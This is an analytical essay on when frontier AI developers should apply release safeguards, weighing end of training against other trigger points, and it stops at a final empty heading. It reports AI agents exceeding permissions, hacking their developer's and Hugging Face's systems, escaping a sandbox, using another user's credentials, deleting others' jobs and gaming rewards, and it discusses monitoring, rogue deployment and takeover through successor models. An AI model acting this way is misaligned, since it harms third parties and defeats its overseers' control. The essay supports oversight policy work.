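# End of Training as the Trigger for Frontier AI Deployment Safeguards

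## From training run to public release

Under the proposed end-of-training rule, the safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing a frontier model to the public would apply from the moment the model finishes training. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability level of its time, such as the best Claude models from Anthropic or the best GPT models from OpenAI. Developers usually bring in their full safeguards at release. By then, their staff and the automated systems working alongside them may have had access to the model for weeks or months.

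Whether the rule is sensible depends a good deal on what happens in those weeks and on exactly what a developer has when training stops.

### Making the model

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and has it guess each next fragment. After every batch, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the correct fragments more likely, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Everything the model learns is stored in the weights, so anyone who has a copy of them, including a thief, can run the model.

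A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the developer's tests of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes training on public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training."

Post-training is necessary because a freshly pretrained model only continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. One main method is to collect good responses and train the model to produce similar ones. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to get its models to reason at length before they answer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI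 employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that reinforcement learning drives much of the recent gain in ability, and that more capable models also get better at gaming their rewards, even bypassing safety guardrails when cheating scores higher.

A model can acquire both useful and dangerous abilities during post-training, which is one reason the end of training is harder to define than it sounds.

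During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), each of which can run like a finished model. Developers normally teach a model during post-training to refuse harmful requests, but they often also make a helpful-only version without that training, which complies with whatever the user asks. Helpful-only models are useful for testing because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know how. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in some of its catastrophic risk assessments for this or a similar reason. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies also use such models for ordinary research and development, because unrestricted models are more valuable there.

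When people talk about "the model" finishing training, they are referring to several versions of it. There is a final version that refuses some requests, perhaps another that refuses none, and earlier checkpoints, some nearly as capable as the final version.

### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The developer then has to find out what the model can do. The large companies do this under a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

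A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. The next threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, whose development is limited by the scarcity of experts; a model crosses it if it could do those experts' job. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that its newest model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the company's top threshold for hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

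Release safeguards are the protections a developer requires before it lets outsiders use a model. They include refusal training, filters that catch misuse, monitoring of what users and the model do, and security for the weights. Only some of these are part of the model itself, which matters a lot for the end-of-training rule. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos, which it offers to vetted people and organisations.

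A developer can therefore finish training a model with much of its protection still to build. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the work that remains between training and release. The developer has to build the right classifiers (programs that flag dangerous exchanges) and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and press. Patel adds further training for general uses, since a company that mainly wants help with AI research has little need for a model that makes good slides. A rule that applied release standards earlier would have to separate the safety work from the commercial work, such as building a public interface, which doesn't affect whether staff can use the model safely.

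### Use inside the company

Meanwhile, people inside the company are using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. External deployment makes it available to customers, the public or other third parties. Legal definitions of the two vary. Internal deployment may be a phase before release, or the company may only ever use the model internally, as Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

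Kwon and Casper describe how much a model's external and internal deployment can differ. Outside customers reach the model through a metered and logged interface, with filters and few permissions. Inside the company, the same weights may run with fewer restrictions and far more access. Staff can rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and the model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs, and call on other AI systems. The justification is that the users are employees, whom the company knows and can hold to account. That is a decent argument about misuse by users, but a much weaker one about the risk that the model itself does something harmful, which the extra permissions make worse.

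OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. These figures cover coding agents generally, not only those running on unreleased models, but they show how much work a new model can take on as soon as staff get access to it.

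OpenAI, at least, now applies some safeguards to internal use too. In July 2026 the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and then tightened its controls. For Astra, it encrypted the checkpoints, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused internal workloads that did not comply. The system it later used to monitor customers' use of Astra grew out of one it had first built for its own staff, whereas safeguards usually apply to customers first.

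### How long the internal lead lasts

The internal-public gap is the lead that a developer's best internal model has over the best public one. It can be measured in time or capability, though time is easier. The older reference point is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The best-documented case for 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version to internal use on 24 February and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic still did not release it to the public, offering it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

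Pistillo collects system card passages suggesting that Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before release, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, but the passages don't give durations. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write that developers generally use models internally for "weeks or months" before release.

For the models of autumn 2026, published dates put an upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. Fable 5.1's training data runs up to its knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so Anthropic cannot have finished training it before then. Anthropic published the system card on 1 September, when the finished model was at most about three months old. The upper limit is probably lower for Astra, which seems likely to have been among the models whose training OpenAI paused for two weeks on 20 July.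 If it was, its training ran into August, and the finished model existed for at most a month before its launch on 3 September.

Even a month of internal use may matter. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote two days after the launch. He said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that the jump in productivity had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. He had a product to promote, and "some of our plans" is a loose measure. Still, it is striking that a company would volunteer this about the period before release. If he is roughly right, either the benefit arrived very fast or staff were already getting much of it from versions that were still in training.

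The lead in capability is harder to pin down, and it can change even when the calendar gap doesn't. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every eight months. A developer with a two-month lead is about 19 percent ahead on that measure ($2^{2/8} \approx 1.19$). If the doubling time falls to four months, the same two-month lead puts the developer about 41 percent ahead ($2^{2/4} \approx 1.41$). Patel makes this point, and also expects the calendar gap to grow. In his view, releasing a model slows the research that a leading company cares about most, and the revenue from today's models is small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

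The dates so far do not support the second half of that prediction. Six months for GPT-4 is longer than any delay documented for 2026. But these figures cover only models that were eventually released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some insiders want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These sources are anonymous and do not quantify "far more powerful". Some public evidence supports them. Mills notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood unproved for more than 150 years, came from a mathematician at Anthropic working with a research model that the company had not released.

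### Five possible trigger points

A trigger point is the event after which a safeguard or duty applies. At least five events between the first day of training and the public launch could serve as one.

1. The start of training. No dangerous model exists yet, so the developer would have to choose its safeguards from a forecast of what the model will be able to do. In return, every checkpoint falls under them. Company language has begun to drift in this direction: an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training", and OpenAI says that since the July incident it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

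2. The end of training. The weights are final and the developer can test the thing itself instead of forecasting. This is where the end-of-training rule would bring in the release safeguards, whether or not anyone has put the model to work and whether or not the company ever plans to sell it.

3. First internal use, when a small group of staff gets access. OpenAI placed a check here for Astra, a set of alignment tests (tests of whether a model stays within the limits its developers set) that could block internal use.

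4. Wide internal use. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before opening it widely to staff, the first time the company had done so, because it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. OpenAI kept Astra under restricted deployment for an initial period before making it broadly available to staff as a coding agent.

5. Public release, the customary point for the full set of safeguards. Release can itself come in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying subscribers and software developers over the following days. In the case of Mythos Preview, a safeguard that waited for publication would have arrived 42 days after internal use began. For a model that stays inside the company for good, it would never arrive.

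Anthropic and OpenAI thus already take some measures at the third and fourth points, but these are narrower than their requirements for release. A 24-hour review is very different from the months of testing and filter-building that a public launch can involve. The end-of-training rule would move the whole release standard to the second point. The order of the five points can also vary somewhat. Anthropic gave staff provisional access to several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and in a case like that, a rule tied strictly to the end of training would take effect later than one tied to first internal use.

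## Proposals to apply safeguards before release, and the reasons given

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly the end-of-training rule. Several people and organisations have proposed something close to it, and they agree that waiting until public release to apply safeguards is too late. They disagree about when safeguards should start and what developers should have to do at that point.

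### Who proposes which trigger

Most of the proposals tie safeguards to use inside the company. An early example is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR asks developers to run such tests before "widespread internal usage" at the latest. That can be well after the end of training, since a small group of staff could already be using the model. METR also asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to secure their weights before developing anything more powerful. It therefore sets different deadlines for different safeguards, unlike the end-of-training rule, which sets one deadline for all of them.

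Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in April 2025, chose internal deployment itself as the trigger for safeguards. They found hardly any existing governance of it and offered their recommendations as a first blueprint. They worried that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) might escape control while doing the company's own AI research, or that a few people might use a powerful model to gain power without anyone outside noticing.

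*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), a report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urges the industry to learn from security practice in nuclear and biological research. It also calls on the US government to evaluate more of the systems that companies use internally and to share intelligence to help companies defend them.

In the more exact IAPS follow-up of April 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report arguing that deployment is safe whenever it internally deploys a "substantially more capable or riskier" model. A model can count as riskier without being more capable, for example if it is a helpful-only version or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a change seriously undermines the earlier safety argument, the developer would have 14 days to provide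 a new one. This trigger can apply when a developer removes the safeguards from a model it finished training months earlier, a case that a rule tied only to the end of training could miss.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved his proposed trigger for safeguards earlier during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for blocking or reversing the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. By November, Amodei (2026) had outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model, including any weaknesses in its alignment, monitoring and security, when they start to train it and again when they first deploy it internally. His outline also includes embedded evaluators and a waiting period before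 a new model can help to build its successors. The government could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the risk assessments. Lifland expects the power to block to involve contested judgement calls, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

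One of Amodei's two triggers comes before the end of training and the other comes after. If a finished model sat on a server for two months between them, the assessment principle would require nothing new. An assessment also demands much less of a developer than a full set of release safeguards.

Of these proposals, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closest to the end-of-training rule. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to set up safety governance before training, then assess the trained model's risks, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing it. The bill would also have prohibited the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a later Assembly analysis. But the assessment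 wasn't due until the model's first use, so a developer could have put it off by leaving the model idle.

Some argue that even the end of training is too late to apply safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, calls on governments to define which systems are too risky to develop. On this view, safeguards applied to a finished model come after the most important decision, which is whether to develop it at all.

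In a survey of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company answered that it requires the same risk management effort for internal and external deployment. Another answered that it had no formal requirements for internal deployment. The end-of-training rule would also require equal effort, but the first company's requirement starts at deployment rather than at the end of training, and its answer was only a ticked box on a questionnaire.

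### Why release is a poor place to start

Testing before release works well for products that mainly endanger their buyers, because buyers aren't exposed to the danger until the product is released. METR gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* similarly argues that a manufacturer can drive a prototype car around its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere. The essay compares AI development to a laboratory studying pathogens, where carelessness can hurt people outside the building.

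METR identifies three ways an unreleased model could cause harm: someone steals it, someone inside the company misuses it, or the model pursues goals that nobody intended. Because the end-of-training rule triggers safeguards at one particular moment, it matters when each danger begins.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Testing the model before release does little to address this, because the weights can be stolen before the release.

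METR adds an argument about reversibility, which is probably the best one for triggering safeguards before a model is used. If a public model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can take it offline so that outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. If internal use turns out to be dangerous, the company can stop it. But stopping a training run doesn't delete the weights it has already produced, and someone can steal them even if nobody at the company ever runs the model again.

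A developer could end the risk by deleting the weights, but only if it did so before any theft and no copy survived. A company is unlikely to destroy something so expensive on suspicion alone.

Some definitions of AI risk already cover possessing or storing a model as well as using it. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one. *The Frontier Act*, a bill from the office of Rep. Trahan in the US Congress, lists "storage" alongside development, use and deployment among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk.

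*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies' security against theft at roughly level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level should disrupt criminal gangs and insiders, but not better-resourced attackers such as nation states. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched it to selected partners. The group could use the running model, which is evidence of loose access controls but only indirect evidence of how easily someone could steal the weights.

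Maheshwari and colleagues think that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. If so, theft does not make the period before release especially dangerous, but there is also no reason to delay weight security until release, since stealing the model is about as hard before release as after. An unreleased model may also be more valuable to a thief, because nobody outside the developer can buy access to its abilities, whereas most people who want a released model's help can pay for a subscription.

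The risk of theft is a reason to apply safeguards before release, but not specifically at the end of training. A checkpoint saved two weeks earlier may be nearly as good as the final model, and so also worth stealing. If possessing a model is enough to make it dangerous, protection has to be in place by the time the first dangerous checkpoint exists.

### Misuse by insiders

METR warns that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Testing after they get access cannot prevent this. METR also objects on political grounds that society as a whole probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful model, even if none of them breaks a law or a company rule.

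Maheshwari and colleagues worry about employees and contractors working with foreign governments or criminal organisations. A capable model makes the ordinary insider problem worse because it increases the damage a malicious insider can do and gives the insider something very valuable to steal or sabotage. Their examples of damage include large cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and corruption of the data that will train the next model.

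Leaving theft aside, an insider has to run the model to misuse it, so the risk begins when an insider gets access. This is usually soon after training, but a researcher who can load a checkpoint has access before training ends. If the company blocks access to a finished model, the end of training changes this risk very little.

### A model with unintended goals

The last of METR's risks is that an AI agent working inside a company might, without any malicious person involved, sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR noted in 2025 that such things could happen even during training, which was mostly speculation then but is less so now.

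In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. During a training run in mid-May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. Two weeks later, an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents running mainly on one of these models broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions.

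The misbehaviour began during training, so a rule that took effect at the end of training would have missed its first signs. The rule would have covered the July tests if the model had finished training by then, but not if it was a checkpoint from a run still in progress. Safeguards tied to release would never have applied, because there was no release.

Release safeguards would probably have helped too. OpenAI ran these tests without some of the protections it gives customers' models. In an evaluation it built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This second claim is somewhat less convincing because OpenAI had improved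 its monitors with hindsight.

METR complained in 2025 that developers who build models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. Hugging Face ended up in roughly the position METR described. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, but did not know which model was behind the attack when it first reported it.

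A few months before the incident, METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. METR expected that to change as models improved.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, also makes a longer-term argument. In its scenario, a company uses a new model internally for AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, and its goals influence the successor's. The company then uses the successor to build another. By the time one of these models could take over the world after a public release, the decisive mistake may have been made several models earlier, in a system outsiders never saw. If this is right,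 even an excellent safety check at release would come too late. The argument applies only to models used in AI research, since a finished model that does no research cannot pass on its goals in this way.

### When each risk begins

| Risk | Earliest start | What changes when training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | During training, with the first checkpoint worth stealing | A thief can now take the finished model |
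| Misuse by insiders | First access, sometimes to a checkpoint | Little by itself, though more staff usually get access soon afterwards |
| A model pursuing unintended goals | During training, once the model can act through tools | Training no longer reinforces bad habits, but the model may get real work and wider permissions |
| Misuse by outside users | External deployment, or a successful theft | Nothing directly |

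None of these risks begins exactly when training ends, which weakens the case for the end-of-training rule but doesn't defeat it. The end of training is the first moment at which a developer can test the final weights, and it usually comes before most staff have access. A rule that starts then also covers a model that the company stores and never uses, which Amodei's assessments would not cover until someone used it. But a developer that waited until the end of training to look for problems would have missed what OpenAI's agents were doing in May.

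### The case for waiting until release

Most of the people who might misuse a model are outside the developer. A developer knows who its employees are, can vet them before giving them access, and can dismiss them or call the police, but it knows very little about most of its customers.

An example with invented figures makes this objection look even stronger. Suppose that one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass murder, that a public product has 100 million users, and that 5,000 employees can use the model before release. The public product then reaches about 100 such people, while the chance that the employees include even one is about 0.5 percent. The average employee would have to be 20,000 times as dangerous as the average customer for the two groups to pose the same total risk. If release safeguards also slow down researchers, applying them months early seems to provide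 very little protection for the research time lost.

METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a company's service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons, and considers such testing probably necessary. *Beware delaying public deployment* also concedes that holding back the first models with a real potential for catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the risk in the short term.

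The calculation treats employees as a random sample of the public, but a foreign intelligence service does not recruit at random. It also assumes that an insider and a customer can do similar amounts of damage. An insider may have access to a helpful-only model, and one who leaked the weights could give an unprotected copy to everyone the filters are meant to stop. Accountability also depends on records of what employees did, which a company may lack even if it knows exactly who they are. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that companies, at a minimum, log all internal use of their frontier models so that they can check for problems afterwards.

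The calculation also leaves out the risk from the model itself. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, points out that the July incident involved no obviously malicious users. Vetting staff more carefully would not have prevented it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply every misuse filter to researchers' use of their own company's model, but it is not a good reason to skip monitoring the model or securing its weights.

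*Beware delaying public deployment* takes the worry about internal use much further. It suggests that the best policy for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research would be to release them to the public before the company uses them for its own research, the reverse of what companies do now. It adds that a model too dangerous to deploy either inside or outside the company might also be too dangerous to train.

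## What counts as the end of training

An end-of-training rule needs a date, and frontier developers don't always have one. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic staff used snapshots from late in its training. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.5 that its staff used early a "pre-final version", and in a passage that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic refers to "versions" of Opus 4.7. In at least two of these cases, people were using a model for work before its developer had finished it.

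Anyone drafting the rule has to choose which event counts as the end of training. Candidates include the end of pretraining, the end of the last reinforcement-learning run, the moment a developer freezes a checkpoint for evaluation, the first use of a checkpoint outside the training team, and the arrival of any checkpoint much more capable than the last one the developer assessed. A company acting in good faith could accept most of these definitions, but they differ in what they leave out and in how easily a company could evade them.

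### The end of pretraining

The end of pretraining is easier to date than the end of any other stage. Pretraining is a single run that occupies a large share of a company's chips, and the logs record the last update to the weights. Prolonging the run to avoid a rule would be expensive.

For practical purposes, a model isn't finished when pretraining ends, because post-training has yet to give it many of its abilities or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Tests at this point would therefore measure a far weaker model than the one staff end up with.

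The end of pretraining may be a decent time to start some safeguards, even though it is a bad definition of a finished model. Monitoring that began then would have covered OpenAI's reinforcement learning in May and June 2026, when its agents first misbehaved.

If a rule applies at the end of pretraining, a developer could reduce what it covers by moving training material into a later stage with another name. The developer could also keep building on an old base model. Suppose a company finished pretraining a model in January and then spent eighteen months on reinforcement learning. The rule would have applied only in January, when tests would have shown very little because the model was not yet capable enough to do well on them.

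### The end of the last reinforcement-learning run

This is probably closest to what people mean when they say a model has finished training. It also looks easy to record, since developers plan these runs as separate projects and can stop and start them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run was on hold in August while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

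The word "last" is hard to apply because nobody knows that a run was the last one until the developer decides not to do another. That decision often depends on how the model behaves once people use it.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, and it also ended every other user's similar jobs. In another, it posted an internal user's code on a public page against that user's wishes. During a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

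Nearly all of these incidents, including the worst, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the training at several points in response, and believes the final version is greatly improved. Developers use the last rounds of training to fix problems found during internal use, so under this definition, safeguards would have begun only with the final version, after most of the incidents had happened.

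The definition is also easy to game. A few researchers with a modest number of chips could keep making tiny updates to a model indefinitely and truthfully say that training had not finished. A launch doesn't necessarily mark the end of training either. OpenAI noted in its preview system card for GPT-5.6 that it continually iterates on its models, so the name of a released model may refer to more than one set of weights. The card's scores for already launched models came from recent snapshots and could differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards.

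### A checkpoint frozen for evaluation

To test a model properly, a developer has to stop changing the copy under test. It can then record the date and a fingerprint of the weights file, a short string of characters that changes if any weight does (whether outsiders could trust that date is a separate problem). This definition fits how companies already decide on safeguards, because they test a frozen checkpoint to determine which capability thresholds a model has crossed. For example, OpenAI relied on evaluations of "final checkpoints" when it judged that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

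The final checkpoint isn't always the most dangerous one. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the release candidate. Some were better at the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, while others were better at hacking or working autonomously. Scores on two of the weapons-related tests fell slightly during training. Anthropic could not explain the drop, but did not believe the model was underperforming on purpose.

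Anthropic counted the best score that any snapshot achieved in each area. A rule could require the same. Otherwise a developer could freeze a snapshot that happened to be weak at biology, assess only that one, and keep using a stronger snapshot.

A company could also avoid freezing any version of its model. If it sells the model, it eventually has to settle on a fixed version, because customers build software around the model and that software may break when the model changes. Kwon and Casper point out that this pressure is missing for models used only inside the company. The case for an end-of-training rule is strongest for models a company never plans to sell, but those are also the models it has the least need to freeze.

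### First use outside the training team

Defining the end of training by the model's first use tracks the risks of insider misuse and of a misbehaving model more closely than defining it by the state of the weights. The developer would record who got access, on what date, to which checkpoint and with which tools. Anthropic gave such a date for Mythos Preview.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review, during which it limited the first usable version to a small testing group and kept it out of tools in which the model could act on its own. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real internal coding requests through the model, and security specialists tried to get it to steal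 its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The teams found no evidence of coherent goals at odds with Anthropic's, and the company opened the model to wider use.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during the monitored use that followed. Anthropic gives a fairly convincing explanation. The worst actions were rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which are hard to reproduce in automated tests. Restricting the model to a small group also meant that it was used in few of the situations that would arise once hundreds of people had it. A longer review would not solve this second problem, so a check before first use cannot replace monitoring afterwards. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

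The definition leaves out the training team and the tests it runs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, which few people would describe as use outside the training team.

A company could exploit that gap by adding several hundred engineers to the team, or by describing their work as testing. Use and testing can overlap even without bad faith. Anthropic described its early access to Opus 4.6 as "provisional internal use and evaluation". Staff widely used the snapshots for ordinary engineering, and the company collected hundreds of observations of the model's behavior from this work. In one case, a snapshot needed to log in to the code-hosting service GitHub. It searched an internal system, found an access token it had identified as another user's, and used it, which affected that user in the same way whether the session was labeled use or testing.

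*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around the problem by defining an internally deployed model according to its tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. If an engineer on the training team used a snapshot to write training code, the snapshot would count as internally deployed, whatever the team was called.

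Use can also grow slowly, which makes the date hard to set. Kwon and Casper describe models passing from experiment to everyday reliance without any single moment that is clearly deployment, and the state laws that refer to "extensive" internal use don't specify one either. Setting the date at the first time someone gets useful work out of a checkpoint would remove the ambiguity, but it would also cover many harmless trials.

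Outsiders sometimes get access before training ends, too. Anthropic gave a few external testers earlier versions of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while it was still working on the models, so training can end after the first external deployment.

### A checkpoint well above the last one assessed

The remaining option is not to define an end of training at all. Any checkpoint, from any stage of training, would trigger the safeguards if it were much more capable than the last version the developer had assessed in full. The developer would record a score for each checkpoint and which version it last assessed in full.

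OpenAI placed stricter internal controls on Astra while the model was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it did so because it had concluded on 6 August, from tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. Some Astra training was still going on when OpenAI published its next statement on 18 August, so if the trigger had been the end of training, the controls would have started at least eleven days later.

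OpenAI also uses an older model as a fixed reference. Under rules it described in August, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy used a cruder measure. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) and every three months in any case.

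### Which version to compare with

A rule of this kind can fail completely if it compares checkpoints with the wrong version. Suppose a developer assesses a model and then saves a new checkpoint every week for 12 weeks. Each checkpoint scores 1 point higher than the one before on a capability index, and the rule requires a new assessment after a gain of 3 points.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
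|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the previous snapshot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain over the last assessed version | 1 | 2 | **3** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 1 | 2 | **3** |

If the developer compares each weekly snapshot with the previous one, the gain is always 1 point and no snapshot qualifies. After 12 weeks, the model is 12 points better than the version the developer assessed, which is four times the 3-point threshold. If the developer instead compares each snapshot with the last assessed version, the snapshots from weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12 qualify.

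Real scores are also noisy. Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured weekly gain then averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and reaches 3 points about 8 percent of the time. Over 12 weeks, comparing each snapshot with the previous one would trigger about one assessment on average, solely because of noise. Comparing each snapshot with the last assessed version would still trigger one about every three weeks.

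A less obvious loophole arises when assessments take time. Suppose each takes two weeks. The developer starts assessing the week 3 snapshot and finishes in week 5, by which time it has a newer version. If it treats the week 5 version as assessed, the next two assessments start in weeks 8 and 13. The number of assessments in the first 12 weeks falls from four to two, and nobody has tested the versions used as baselines. The baseline has to be the exact checkpoint that was tested.

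A developer might instead compare a new model with the most capable one it has assessed, which saves a lot of repeated work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, although without safeguards it was somewhat more capable than its own predecessor on most of the hacking tests. However, the comparison is reassuring only if the new model gets the protections that made the old one acceptable. For Mythos Preview, those included restricting access to a limited set of partners.

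### What a capability score leaves out

A new snapshot can behave worse without being more capable. OpenAI has a way to check for this. It took recordings of its own coding agents at work, some running on GPT-5.4 Thinking and some on the early version of GPT-5.5, and cut them off partway through. GPT-5.4 Thinking and the newer GPT-5.5 each continued from the same points, with a simulator in place of the company's real systems, and an automated monitor graded what they did. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse in several categories, though nearly all of the difference was in minor misbehaviour. A rule could require a test like this whenever a developer replaces the version its staff are using, whether or not the capability score has changed.

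The score also stops measuring improvement once a model reaches the top of the scale, because the next snapshot can't score higher however much better it is. Opus 4.6 solved close to 100 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic acknowledged that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in that area.

A developer could avoid the trigger by testing less. If the rule applies only when a score has risen by 3 points, a developer that runs no tests has no rise to report. It could also use an index that averages many skills, so that a large jump in one dangerous area hardly moves the index. Anthropic's practice of taking the best result in each area would help with the averaging problem, provided the rule set a separate margin for each area.

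### Systems that never stop changing

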